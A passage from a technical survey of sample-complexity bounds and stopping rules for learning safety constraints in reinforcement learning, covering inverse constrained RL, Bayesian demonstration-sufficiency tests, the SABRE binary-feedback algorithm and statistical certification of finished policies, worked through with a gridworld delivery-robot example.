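samples, provided that ε is small enough. The number of constraints matters little, because the same model of the dynamics serves all of them. On the robot's floor with ten-step episodes, going from one constraint to a hundred adds about a quarter. The square of S comes from the proof. Without constraints, theorists can characterise the best policy one state at a time, but this fails in a CMDP, so the estimates have to be accurate for all policies at once.

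*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) removes the extra factor of S for a learner that has to explore. If small violations are acceptable, SAH³/ε² samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, which matches a lower bound for problems without constraints. If the final policy must not exceed the threshold, the number rises to SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), which also matches a lower bound. Here ζ is the slack, the margin by which the safest policy stays below the threshold.

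The table applies these results to the robot's floor, with ε = 0.1 and a horizon of ten steps, and omits logarithms and the unspecified constants. The slack is 0.3, the same as for the crossing, which the robot can avoid entirely.

| What the learner has to find out | Order of the bound | On the robot's floor |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics, with small violations allowed | SAH³/ε² | 4 × 10⁷ |
| Dynamics, with no violation allowed | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
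| Dynamics and a reward correction | 4γ²R_max²SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | 1.3 × 10⁹ |
| Dynamics and all feasible cost functions | σ²SA/((1 − γ)²ε²) | 5 × 10¹³ |

The bound for inferring costs is about a million times the bound for known constraints with small violations. Part of the gap may come from a loose proof. The rows also measure different kinds of error, since the first two bound the shortfall and violation of a final policy, while the last two bound errors in a set of explanations.

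The second row gives no finite number for the stairwell because no policy can get below a threshold of zero, so the slack is zero.

In systems that run without end, the long-run average replaces the total over an episode. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a similar bound for this case, which scales with 1/(ε²ζ²) if no violation is allowed. The bound has a single factor that depends on how slowly the system settles into its long-run behaviour, instead of powers of the horizon.

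### Lower bounds and faster rates

Yue, Li and Liu leave lower bounds for constraint inference to future work, so their result does not show that the sixth power of 1/(1 − γ) is necessary. The theory is more developed for inferred rewards. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) reviews work on the set of all rewards that explain an expert, including a lower bound for learners with a generative model and an algorithm whose sample complexity matches it.

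Recovering the whole set may also be more than a learner needs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a single reward, a weighted sum of known features, from n expert trajectories in an environment the learner knows. They measure how much the distance between the learner's and the expert's trajectory distributions exceeds the minimum the features allow. This excess shrinks like 1/n, whereas earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning shrank like 1/√n. Making the excess ten times smaller therefore takes ten times as many trajectories instead of a hundred times as many. The squared error in the weights also shrinks like 1/n, in the directions the data can identify. They prove that no method can improve on this rate for the weights, up to logarithmic factors, when the dynamics are deterministic and the expert fits the model.

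They don't assume that the expert visits every state. But their learner's policy is entropy-regularised, so with bounded rewards it gives every action a positive probability. An expert who obeys a hard constraint never takes some actions, so no finite reward in this model can reproduce this behaviour exactly.

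## Choosing a confidence level and testing whether the demonstrations suffice

With most of the bounds so far, a designer calculates how much data to collect before seeing any of it. That amount has to cover the worst case, which is why exploring the robot's small floor could take 5 × 10¹³ samples. A designer can instead collect demonstrations in batches and check after each batch whether they are enough. The check needs a rule that turns the data collected so far into a confidence level.

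### Counting safe outcomes

The simplest such rule applies to a single fixed policy. Suppose a supervisor watches n independent runs, and all of them are safe. Let p be the unknown probability that a run is safe. If every value of p between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior), then by Bayes' rule the updated distribution of p (the posterior) is a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 and 1, whose density is proportional to pⁿ.

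Under this posterior, p lies below x with probability x^(n+1). In this section λ is a confidence level, and the lower quantile at confidence λ is the value that p exceeds with posterior probability λ:

lower quantile = (1 − λ)^(1/(n+1))

With no data, the lower quantile at 90% confidence is 0.10. After 21 safe runs it is 0.1^(1/22), or 0.90, and it reaches 0.99 after 229 safe runs. One unsafe run after the first 21 safe ones lowers the quantile from 0.90 to 0.84, and the supervisor then needs 15 more safe runs, 36 in total, to bring it back to 0.90.

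### Two meanings of 90%

The 90% above is a posterior probability, calculated with the data fixed and p uncertain. The Gaussian process that Chou and colleagues fit to constraints also gives probabilities of this kind. In most of the earlier bounds, 1 − δ is a probability over repeated datasets with p fixed, so δ limits how often unlucky data would mislead the learner.

For the supervisor, the two calculations give almost the same number of runs. If p is below 0.9, the chance of 22 safe runs in a row is less than 0.9²², or 9.8%, so a rule that issues a certificate after 22 safe runs certifies such a policy at most 10% of the time. The posterior calculation gave 21 runs because the uniform prior has the same effect as one extra safe run.

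The two guarantees still differ. Suppose every policy tested has p = 0.85. About 2.8% of them pass all 22 runs, and every certificate is wrong. The guarantee about repeated datasets holds, because it only limits how often a bad policy gets a certificate, and 2.8% is below the 10% limit. The posterior guarantee is about the policies that get certificates, and it fails here because it assumes that all values of p are equally common.

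Checking after every batch affects only the frequentist guarantee, which is about repeated datasets. If the prior is right, the posterior is valid whenever the learner stops. But testing a fixed bad policy many times gives it many chances to pass, so a frequentist rule has to limit the probability that it passes even one of the tests.

### Replacing the counts with a network

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents CA-ICRL, a method that infers constraints using the lower quantile of a Beta distribution. The goal is a constraint at least as strict as the true one with probability λ.

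1. The user supplies demonstrations, the known task reward, a confidence level λ and a target for the reward the policy should earn.
2. A neural network compares a candidate trajectory with each demonstration. Every comparison produces two numbers between 0 and 1, which act as fractions of a safe outcome and of an unsafe one. Together they determine the two parameters of a Beta distribution.
3. The lower quantile of this distribution at confidence λ becomes the trajectory's safety score.
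4. A planner looks for the policy that earns the most reward within a constraint built from these scores.
5. An update adjusts the network to make the demonstrations more probable relative to the trajectories the planner prefers. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat many times.
6. If the final policy earns less than the target, the user collects more demonstrations and trains again.

In the paper's lane-change example, the Beta distribution describes the fraction of people who would judge the manoeuvre safe. With few demonstrations, the distribution should be wide and its lower quantile low, so the constraint is strict and the policy gets little reward. More demonstrations should narrow the distribution and relax the constraint.

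### Why the learned counts carry no guarantee

The supervisor's 21 outcomes were independent tests of the policy in question, whereas the network's counts come from comparisons with other trajectories. Suppose the delivery robot has 150 recordings of the route along the bottom row and up the right-hand column, and the network compares them with a route across the stairwell. If each comparison adds 0.14 of a safe outcome and nothing unsafe, the total is 21 and the safety score at 90% confidence is 0.90, even though nobody has ever tested a route across the stairwell.

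Training does not correct this, because it uses only the lower quantile of the Beta distribution. At 90% confidence, 21 safe counts give a lower quantile of 0.1^(1/22). At 99%, 43 safe counts give 0.01^(1/44), which is equal. A network with enough demonstrations to compare can therefore meet the stricter confidence level by roughly doubling its counts, and the constraint and likelihood stay the same whether or not those counts match the evidence.

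The number of demonstrations does limit how high the score can go, since each contributes at most one safe outcome. With 150 demonstrations, the score cannot exceed 0.985 at 90% confidence or 0.998 at 30%. Having less data therefore makes the score more cautious, but only by limiting the highest scores.

Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a policy that never violates the true constraint. They also assume that the demonstrators never make mistakes.

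### Tests on simulated robots and highways

The tests of CA-ICRL used five robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with random noise in their movements. The half-cheetah, ant and walker robots must not move too far backwards, the swimmer must not move too far forwards, and a cart balancing a pole must not move too far left. Two further tasks used recordings of human drivers on German highways. One required a gap of at least 20 metres, and the other a speed of at most 40 metres per second. Each experiment compared CA-ICRL with four other methods over 50 repetitions.

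At 70% confidence, the share of trajectories that violated the constraint fell below 30% for every robot except the cart. CA-ICRL had fewer violations than the other methods and earned more reward in trajectories without violations, although some of the differences on the cart were not statistically significant.

Three experiments with the walker varied the requirements:

- At 80% confidence, violations fell below 20% with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations, and more demonstrations brought more reward.
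- With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% in steps of 20 points reduced both violations and reward.
- At 80% confidence, raising the reward target from 1,000 to 2,000 increased the number of demonstrations the method needed.

In a separate test with up to 20,000 demonstrations, performance improved only slightly beyond 300.

In practice, a higher confidence setting makes the policy more cautious. The likelihood alone does not enforce this, so part of the effect probably comes from early training. Subramanian and colleagues observed that a high setting makes the policy cautious from the start.

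The violation rates don't show that the constraint is strict enough with probability λ. If it were, the average violation rate would be at most 1 − λ, but a rate that low is also possible when the constraint is too loose. For example, a learner would easily pass the 70% test if its constraint were slightly looser than the true one in all 50 repetitions but only 10% of trajectories had violations each time.

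The paper's calibration test is also indirect. It used 250 feasible and 250 infeasible trajectories in each robot environment, grouped them by the network's predicted probability that they were feasible, and compared this probability with the actual accuracy in each group. The average gap was smaller than for an earlier method that also learns a distribution over constraints, except on the cart, where the two were similar. This is evidence that the predicted probabilities are informative on such a mixture of trajectories. Testing the confidence level itself would require training on many datasets and counting how often the learned constraint was at least as strict as the true one.

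Checking whether the demonstrations suffice also takes a lot of computing time. The robot experiments took an average of 80 hours on a machine with two graphics processors, and every new batch of demonstrations requires more training. Zhang and colleagues add that such uncertainty-aware methods still need online data. Training on a real robot could therefore cause the accidents that the constraint is meant to prevent.

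### A reward target can reward mistakes

Another weakness of the stopping rule is that the user can set a target return that no safe route achieves. On the delivery robot's trip from (3, 5) to (7, 5), the safe detour returns 0.48 and the route across the stairs returns 0.73. If the target is 0.6, the robot can't reach it under a correct constraint, so the user keeps collecting demonstrations and the loop stops only when the learned constraint is wrong.

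Setting a target that a safe policy can reach avoids the extreme case, but the user has to know how much reward a safe policy can get. The rule also cannot distinguish whether a policy gets more reward because the data have ruled out false constraints or because the network has dropped a true one.

### Stopping when little reward is at stake

A more informative test measures how much worse the policy could be than the best one. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound this loss when the learner doesn't know the demonstrator's reward. Their model has no separate constraints, so hazards have to be represented as negative rewards.

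The method starts with a uniform prior over the weights of known features. It assumes that the expert chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(cQ), where Q is the return from taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards, and c measures the expert's reliability. It then samples reward functions from the posterior and calculates the policy's loss under each one. The bound is a high quantile of these losses.

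With 500 draws, the simple estimate of the 95% quantile is the 475th smallest loss. Brown and Niekum would use the 483rd, which allows for random error in the draws with 95% confidence. The quantile's 95% is a posterior probability about the expert's reward, while the 95% confidence concerns only error in the draws, which more computing time can reduce without new demonstrations.

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random nine-by-nine grids with eight kinds of terrain. The average bound on the loss was 0.94 after one demonstration of 100 steps and 0.13 after nine. The bound was correct in 98% of cases. An older bound by Syed and Schapire, based on Hoeffding's inequality, gave 143 after one demonstration and 48 after nine, which is useless because no policy in these grids can lose more than 20. Brown and Niekum report that the older bound needs 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. The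 formula in their appendix gives about 11,800 for the same settings, which is still far more than the one demonstration their own bound needed.

Much of this difference comes from the new bound's weaker guarantee. The older bound holds for every possible reward, with a probability over repeated datasets. The new bound relies on the prior and the model of the expert. The experiment favored it by drawing the true rewards from the same uniform distribution as the prior.

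The assumed reliability c can matter even more. Suppose an expert goes left at a fork, and the learner knows only that one side is better by 1. With c = 3, this choice makes it 95% probable that left is better. With c = 1, the probability is 73%, and reaching 95% takes three such choices. A designer who overestimates the expert will therefore stop collecting demonstrations too early. In Brown and Niekum's test with experts who acted randomly 20% of the time, the bound was highly accurate for moderate values of c up to 10, but with c = 50 it was often lower than the true loss.

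Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the bound into a stopping rule. They divide the policy's loss by the loss of a policy that moves at random, so the user can set the threshold ε as a percentage. The robot stops asking for demonstrations when

P( normalised loss ≤ ε | demonstrations ) ≥ λ

They compared this rule with two simpler ones at λ = 0.95, in a gridworld, a driving task, a moon-landing game and a task with a lava pit. The first stops when new demonstrations no longer change the policy. In the gridworld and driving tasks it needed slightly fewer demonstrations than the Bayesian rule but was much less accurate, because several similar demonstrations in a row can leave a bad policy unchanged. The second holds back some demonstrations and stops when the policy reproduces them. It was about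 as accurate as the Bayesian rule but needed more data. The older kind of bound would require between 65,000 and 3.7 million demonstrations for thresholds from 50% down to 10%.

The rule's rate of falsely declaring the demonstrations sufficient stayed below 5% until about 20% of them were suboptimal. In a study with 11 people, the rule ended the demonstrations after participants had shown the right action in 22% of the gridworld's states and 25% of the driving states, compared with 45% to 69% under the other rules. Participants also rated its policies higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

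A policy with a low normalised loss can still be unsafe. Suppose only falling down the stairs reduces the robot's reward, and a robot acting at random falls on half of its runs. A robot with a normalised loss of 10% then falls on one run in twenty. A designer who can accept only one fall in a thousand runs has to set ε at 0.2%, far below the thresholds in these experiments.

### Bounds on the number of questions

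The Bayesian rules above determine when to stop, but they don't bound how long that will take. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) proves such a bound for a learner that chooses where the expert demonstrates. The learner knows the dynamics and stops when, with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, its policy's return is within ε of the best. The expert is Boltzmann-rational with a known reliability β, which plays the same role as c.

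The proof has three steps. As long as no policy meets the criterion, there is a state where the learner's chosen action is worse than the best one by at least (1 − γ)ε, with a posterior probability of at least δ/S. An expert would behave differently in that state depending on whether the learner's action is right or wrong, so a demonstration there provides at least a certain amount of information on average. The learner's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can gain that amount only a limited number of times. With S states and A actions, the expected number of questions is at most

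4 ln 3 · A³(A − 1)⁴S² / ( δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² )

For a ten-by-ten grid with five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 9 × 10¹² questions. In the experiments on such grids, a variant that gives more weight to states the policy visits often needed about 50 questions, but the theorem covers only the unweighted version.

The worst case requires so much data because the expert's choices are noisy. When one of two actions is better by only (1 − γ)ε = 0.01, an expert with β = 4 chooses it 51% of the time. It takes about 6,800 observations to have a 95% probability that the majority of choices favor the better action. If the difference is 1, the expert is 55 times as likely to choose the better action, and a single observation is usually enough. Large differences are common in the random grids. As Bajgar and colleagues note, if the expert is optimal, seeing each state once is enough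 to determine the best policy. That means at most 100 questions on this grid.

The choice of where to request demonstrations also matters. An earlier method requests them where the expert's actions seem least predictable. In one test grid, it kept requesting demonstrations from a "jail" cell that no action leads out of. All actions there are equally good, so the expert always chooses at random and the learner gains no information. The new method learned an optimal policy within ten steps in all 16 versions of this grid.

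*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee over repeated datasets instead. The expert's reward is fixed and unknown, and the learner chooses the dynamics, such as dry or icy roads, under which the expert demonstrates. After a warm-up that cycles through all the available dynamics, the method constructs an ellipsoid around its estimate of the reward weights. With probability at least 1 − δ over the demonstrations, the true weights lie in the ellipsoid at every later round, so repeated checking doesn't weaken the guarantee. The loss under the worst of the available dynamics then shrinks roughly like 1/n after n rounds.

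It is harder to know when the warm-up is over. The information it requires grows with the fourth power of the horizon, so going from 18 steps to 36 multiplies it by about 15. The exact requirement also depends on the unknown reward, and a designer can compute only a loose version of it. In the experiments, a much shorter warm-up worked well, and the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. However, the proof doesn't cover rounds before the full warm-up is complete.

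| Method | What it tries to limit | Kind of probability | Assumed expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subramanian and colleagues | Looseness of the inferred constraint | Posterior in form, without a proof | Never makes mistakes; known reward |
| Brown and Niekum; Trinh and colleagues | Lost reward | Posterior | Noisy, with an assumed reliability |
| Bajgar and colleagues | Lost reward | Posterior | Noisy, with a known reliability |
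| Villin and colleagues | Lost reward under each of the available dynamics | Repeated datasets | Entropy-regularised, with a known temperature |

Villin and colleagues also extend their results to experts who don't fit the model, for example because the designer assumed the wrong temperature. The guarantee then has an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour, and more demonstrations do not remove it. Testing the finished policy by having a supervisor label its runs requires no model of the expert, because each label is one of the independent outcomes that the Beta calculation counts.

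## Learning what is safe from yes-or-no labels (SABRE)

A supervisor can label a robot's actions as safe or unsafe while the robot is still learning. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) uses such labels in an algorithm called SABRE, which never takes an unsafe action, even during training. The paper gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that must not roll down a staircase. Its owner can easily tell whether a particular move is safe, but would find it hard to express the danger as a number.

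The robot asks its questions between episodes. It can ask about any action, but only in states it has already visited, because its only description of a state may be something like a camera image. For example, a delivery robot that has been beside the stairwell can ask whether moving right from there is safe without making the move. The method also requires a known class of safety rules that has finite VC dimension and contains the true rule, and a known policy that is safe in every state, such as standing still.

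### Acting only where all the rules agree

The learner keeps every rule in the class that fits all the labels so far. For each action in each state, there are then three possibilities:

- If every remaining rule allows the action, the robot may take it.
- If every remaining rule forbids the action, the robot never takes it.
- If the rules disagree, the robot avoids the action for now and asks about it after visiting the state.

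The true rule is always among the remaining ones, so any action they all allow is certain to be safe, as with the closure of a set of safe examples. Here, the learner also gets "unsafe" labels, which help it eliminate wrong rules much faster.

Suppose the delivery robot can pick up any whole number of kilograms from 1 to 1,000, and loads are safe up to an unknown limit. The true limit is 300. Recordings of safe deliveries can only rule out limits that are too low, so even if they include every safe load, any limit from 300 to 1,000 still fits. If demonstrators choose safe loads at random, it takes about 900 deliveries to have a 95% chance of recording a 300-kilogram load.

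With a labeller, the robot can start by asking about 500 kilograms. If the labeller says "unsafe", the robot can rule out every limit of 500 or more, which is half of them. It then asks about 250 kilograms, and if the labeller says "safe", it can rule out every limit below 250. Ten such questions always identify the limit, because they can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities and there are only 1,001. Even if the robot goes through the loads in random order and skips those whose label it can already infer, it needs only about 13 questions on average.

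In this example, an unsafe label narrows the search but doesn't permit any heavier load. With other classes, an unsafe label can prove that something else is safe. In the earlier example of one forbidden rectangle and four visited lanes, labeling a move right from (3, 5) as unsafe proves that the 55 unvisited cells outside the central block are safe. The motion-planning method needed an optimal demonstrator with a known goal to learn this from a detour.

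### Looking for doubtful states

A robot that only pursues its reward may rarely visit the states where a label would be useful, so SABRE explores to find them. In each round, the robot receives an artificial reward of 1 for every step in a state with at least one doubtful action. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm looks for a policy that collects as much of this reward as possible, using only policies already known to be safe. The robot follows this policy for a batch of episodes and then asks for labels on the doubtful actions in the states it has seen.

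Bennett and colleagues prove that this exploration also makes the final policy useful. Let U be the highest probability with which any safe policy encounters a doubtful action during an episode of H steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step. One cautious option is to follow the best safe policy until it reaches a state with a doubtful action, and to use the known safe policy there. This loses at most H in reward, with a probability of at most U, so

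loss of the final policy ≤ loss compared with the best policy known to be safe + H × U

For an 18-step episode, keeping the second term below 0.05 requires U to be below about 0.3%.

The algorithm explores in H stages because the robot can't explore the states that follow a doubtful action until it has a label for that action. After one stage, the robot almost always knows which first moves are safe. After two stages, it almost always knows which first and second moves are safe, and so on to the end of the episode.

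### How many labels and how many episodes

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's return is within ε of the best safe policy's. The number of labels depends on the VC dimension d_VC and two other measures of difficulty.

The policy-cover dimension d_Π measures how many policies the robot needs to reach everything that safe policies can reach. It is at most S, the number of states.

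The disagreement coefficient d_θ measures how large a region nearly correct rules can disagree on, relative to their error. For each r, consider the region where at least two of the rules that differ from the true one with probability at most r disagree. The coefficient is the largest ratio of that region's probability to r. For a limit on a line it is at most 2, because nearly correct limits can lie on either side of the true one, and each side adds at most r to the region's probability.

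The table below lists the numbers the guarantee requires, omitting constants and smaller logarithms. The last column is for a finite environment with A actions and a standard learning algorithm.

| | Labels | Episodes to learn the safety rule | Episodes to find good policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the bound | A H² d_Π d_θ² d_VC ln(1/ε) ln(1/δ) | H⁴ d_Π d_θ² d_VC ln(1/δ)/ε | H⁸S²A/ε² |
| Twice the VC dimension | × 2 | × 2 | no change |
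| Twice the disagreement coefficient | × 4 | × 4 | no change |
| Twice the horizon | × 4 | × 16 | × 256 |
| ε reduced from 0.1 to 0.01 | × 2 | × 10 | × 100 |

The last column follows the version that Bennett, Misra and Kallus published in 2023, which has S² where the preprint has S⁴. The preprint's proof gives ln²(1/δ) for the labels, but its theorem has only ln(1/δ).

The number of labels depends only logarithmically on ε because each batch of labels removes a fixed share of the remaining doubt. With high probability, labeling a number of random doubtful states proportional to d_θ²d_VC is enough to eliminate every rule that is often wrong. The disagreement coefficient then limits how much doubt the surviving rules can cause. As doubtful states become rarer, the robot needs more episodes to find each one, but it doesn't need more labels per batch.

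A small VC dimension doesn't guarantee a small disagreement coefficient. Suppose at most one of 100 equally visited cells is forbidden, and in fact none is. This class has a VC dimension of 1. Each wrong rule mislabels only 1% of the cells, but together the rules disagree about all of them, so the coefficient is 100. The labeller has to check every cell, because a safe label for one cell gives no information about the others.

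The last column gives about 4 × 10¹⁶ episodes for the robot's floor, with 18 moves and ε = 0.1. The label bound is about 3.6 million for a single forbidden rectangle, with a disagreement coefficient of 1 and δ = 0.05. But the floor has only 400 state-action pairs, and the robot never asks about the same pair twice, so 400 labels are always enough. The label bound is useful when there are too many states to list, for example when a camera produces a different image on every visit.

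### What the labels cannot repair

Safety depends on the true rule being in the class, which Bennett and colleagues describe as a major limitation. As in the motion-planning example, a robot that assumes a single forbidden rectangle can "prove" that a second stairwell is safe and then never ask about it. A wrong label can cause the same kind of error. If the labeller mistakenly calls a load of 500 kilograms safe, the robot concludes that every lighter load is safe too.

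A larger class is more likely to contain the true rule but requires more labels. Some very flexible classes can fit any labelling, so the learner remains unsure about every unlabelled action. For these classes, Bennett and colleagues suggest assuming a minimum gap between safe and unsafe actions.

The known safe policy is also a strong assumption. *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) points out that even a Formula One driver has no safe action at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall. SABRE can avoid this problem if the labeller also marks as unsafe every earlier action that could lead there. The labeller then has to judge both where the wall is and how well the car brakes.

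Their own algorithm, LoBiSaRL, assumes instead that the chance of a "safe" label depends on a weighted sum of known features, which change gradually from state to state. It also needs a reference policy that changes the state only slightly at each step, such as driving at a low constant speed. It uses these assumptions to estimate how much less safe later steps could become. It accepts noisy labels, but its guarantee is weaker than SABRE's because it keeps the whole episode safe with probability at least 1 − δ, not with certainty.

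*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) studies a learner that can consult a mentor during the run. The learner's total expected shortfall relative to the mentor should approach zero over time. This is reassuring only if the mentor is almost always safe.

### An experiment with hidden states

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a simulated task with five steps, four actions and 21 hidden states, which the learner saw only through noisy observations. One route earned little reward but gave informative examples to label, while another earned more but revealed the safety rule slowly. The rule was linear in known features. To check an action, the learner solved two linear programs to find the highest and lowest safety scores any remaining rule could give it. If neither score was negative, the action was safe.

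Each of five repetitions ran for 7,000 episodes. SABRE used 5,500 to learn the safety rule, 1,000 to improve the reward and 500 to run the final policy. It came close to the best possible return, took no unsafe actions, and needed labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. An ordinary learning algorithm reached a similar return but took many unsafe actions.

The lack of unsafe actions follows from the proof because the true rule was in the class by design, so the small number of labels is the more informative result. However, Bennett and colleagues also tested a simpler method that pursued only the task reward. It used actions known to be safe, asked about doubtful ones, and did almost as well. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the special exploration is necessary, although the proof relies on it.

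### Noisy measurements of a linear constraint

Numerical feedback can be more informative than a yes or no. If the strain on the delivery robot rises in a straight line with its load, two exact strain readings determine the load limit. But the advantage may be small in practice. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) trained a filter to select safe recordings, using either the total cost of each of 200 trajectories or only whether it was over budget. The numerical costs brought no improvement in these environments, where a few features clearly separated safe from unsafe behaviour.

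*Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) studies noisy numerical feedback. The learner must choose the best safe option from a finite list, such as a list of bidding strategies. Each option has d known features, and its reward and m safety costs are weighted sums of those features, with unknown weights. Each time the learner tries an option, it receives noisy measurements of the reward and of each safety cost.

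Their algorithm, BESIDE, measures each option only as precisely as necessary. If an option is clearly worse than one already known to be safe, the learner doesn't need to know whether it is safe. If an option is clearly unsafe, its exact reward doesn't matter. With K options, the number of measurements is at most of order

(d/ε²)(ln(mK) + ln(1/δ))

For ten features, one constraint, 1,000 options, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 9,900 measurements. Doubling the number of options adds about 700 measurements, but halving ε quadruples the total, because averaging out noise takes many repetitions. SABRE's labels have no noise, so the number of labels it needs depends only logarithmically on ε.

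The guarantee is also weaker than SABRE's, because the learner may try unsafe options before it chooses one, and its final choice may exceed each safety limit by up to ε. The problem also has no sequence of states, so the learner never has to find a safe route to the next measurement.

Camilleri and colleagues also adapted the method to yes-or-no labels, but gave no proof for this version. They used it to predict which of 48,842 people had a high income, while limiting the share of positive predictions that were false. For the same share of false positives, the method needed about half as many labels as picking people to label at random.

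### Testing the finished policy

A designer who only wants to know whether a finished policy is safe can skip learning the rule and label complete runs of the policy. Let p be the unknown probability that a run violates the constraint. The chance of seeing no violation in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is above 1%, this chance is below 0.99ⁿ, which falls under 5% at n = 299. A designer who sees 299 runs without a violation can therefore rule out a violation rate above 1% with 95% confidence. In general, the test needs

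n ≥ ln(1/δ)/(−ln(1 − p))

| Violation rate to rule out | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| one in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

The formula has no term for the environment, such as the number of floor cells, because each run gives one yes-or-no result and only the probability of that result matters. It has no term for the VC dimension because the designer fixes the policy before the test, whereas Wu and colleagues used the same data to choose a barrier function and to certify it.

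Testing many policies creates a similar problem. If a designer tests 20 policies that each fail on slightly more than 1% of runs, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Testing 100 policies with a joint confidence of 95% takes 757 runs per policy.

A test can also cause the harm it is meant to detect. A policy that violates the constraint on 1% of runs has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 299 runs. A supervisor who reacts in time can prevent the damage with an emergency stop and count every interrupted run as a violation. A simulator avoids physical harm, but the result applies to the real robot only if the simulator reproduces the real violation rate.

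The result also applies only to the tested policy, in the tested environment, with the same mix of tasks. If the designer retrains the robot or polishes the floor, the tests have to start over. A policy may also pass easily while always failing on a task that makes up 0.1% of the runs. To rule out a violation rate above 1% at each of 20 addresses, with 95% confidence for all 20 together, the designer needs 597 runs per address, or 11,940 in total.
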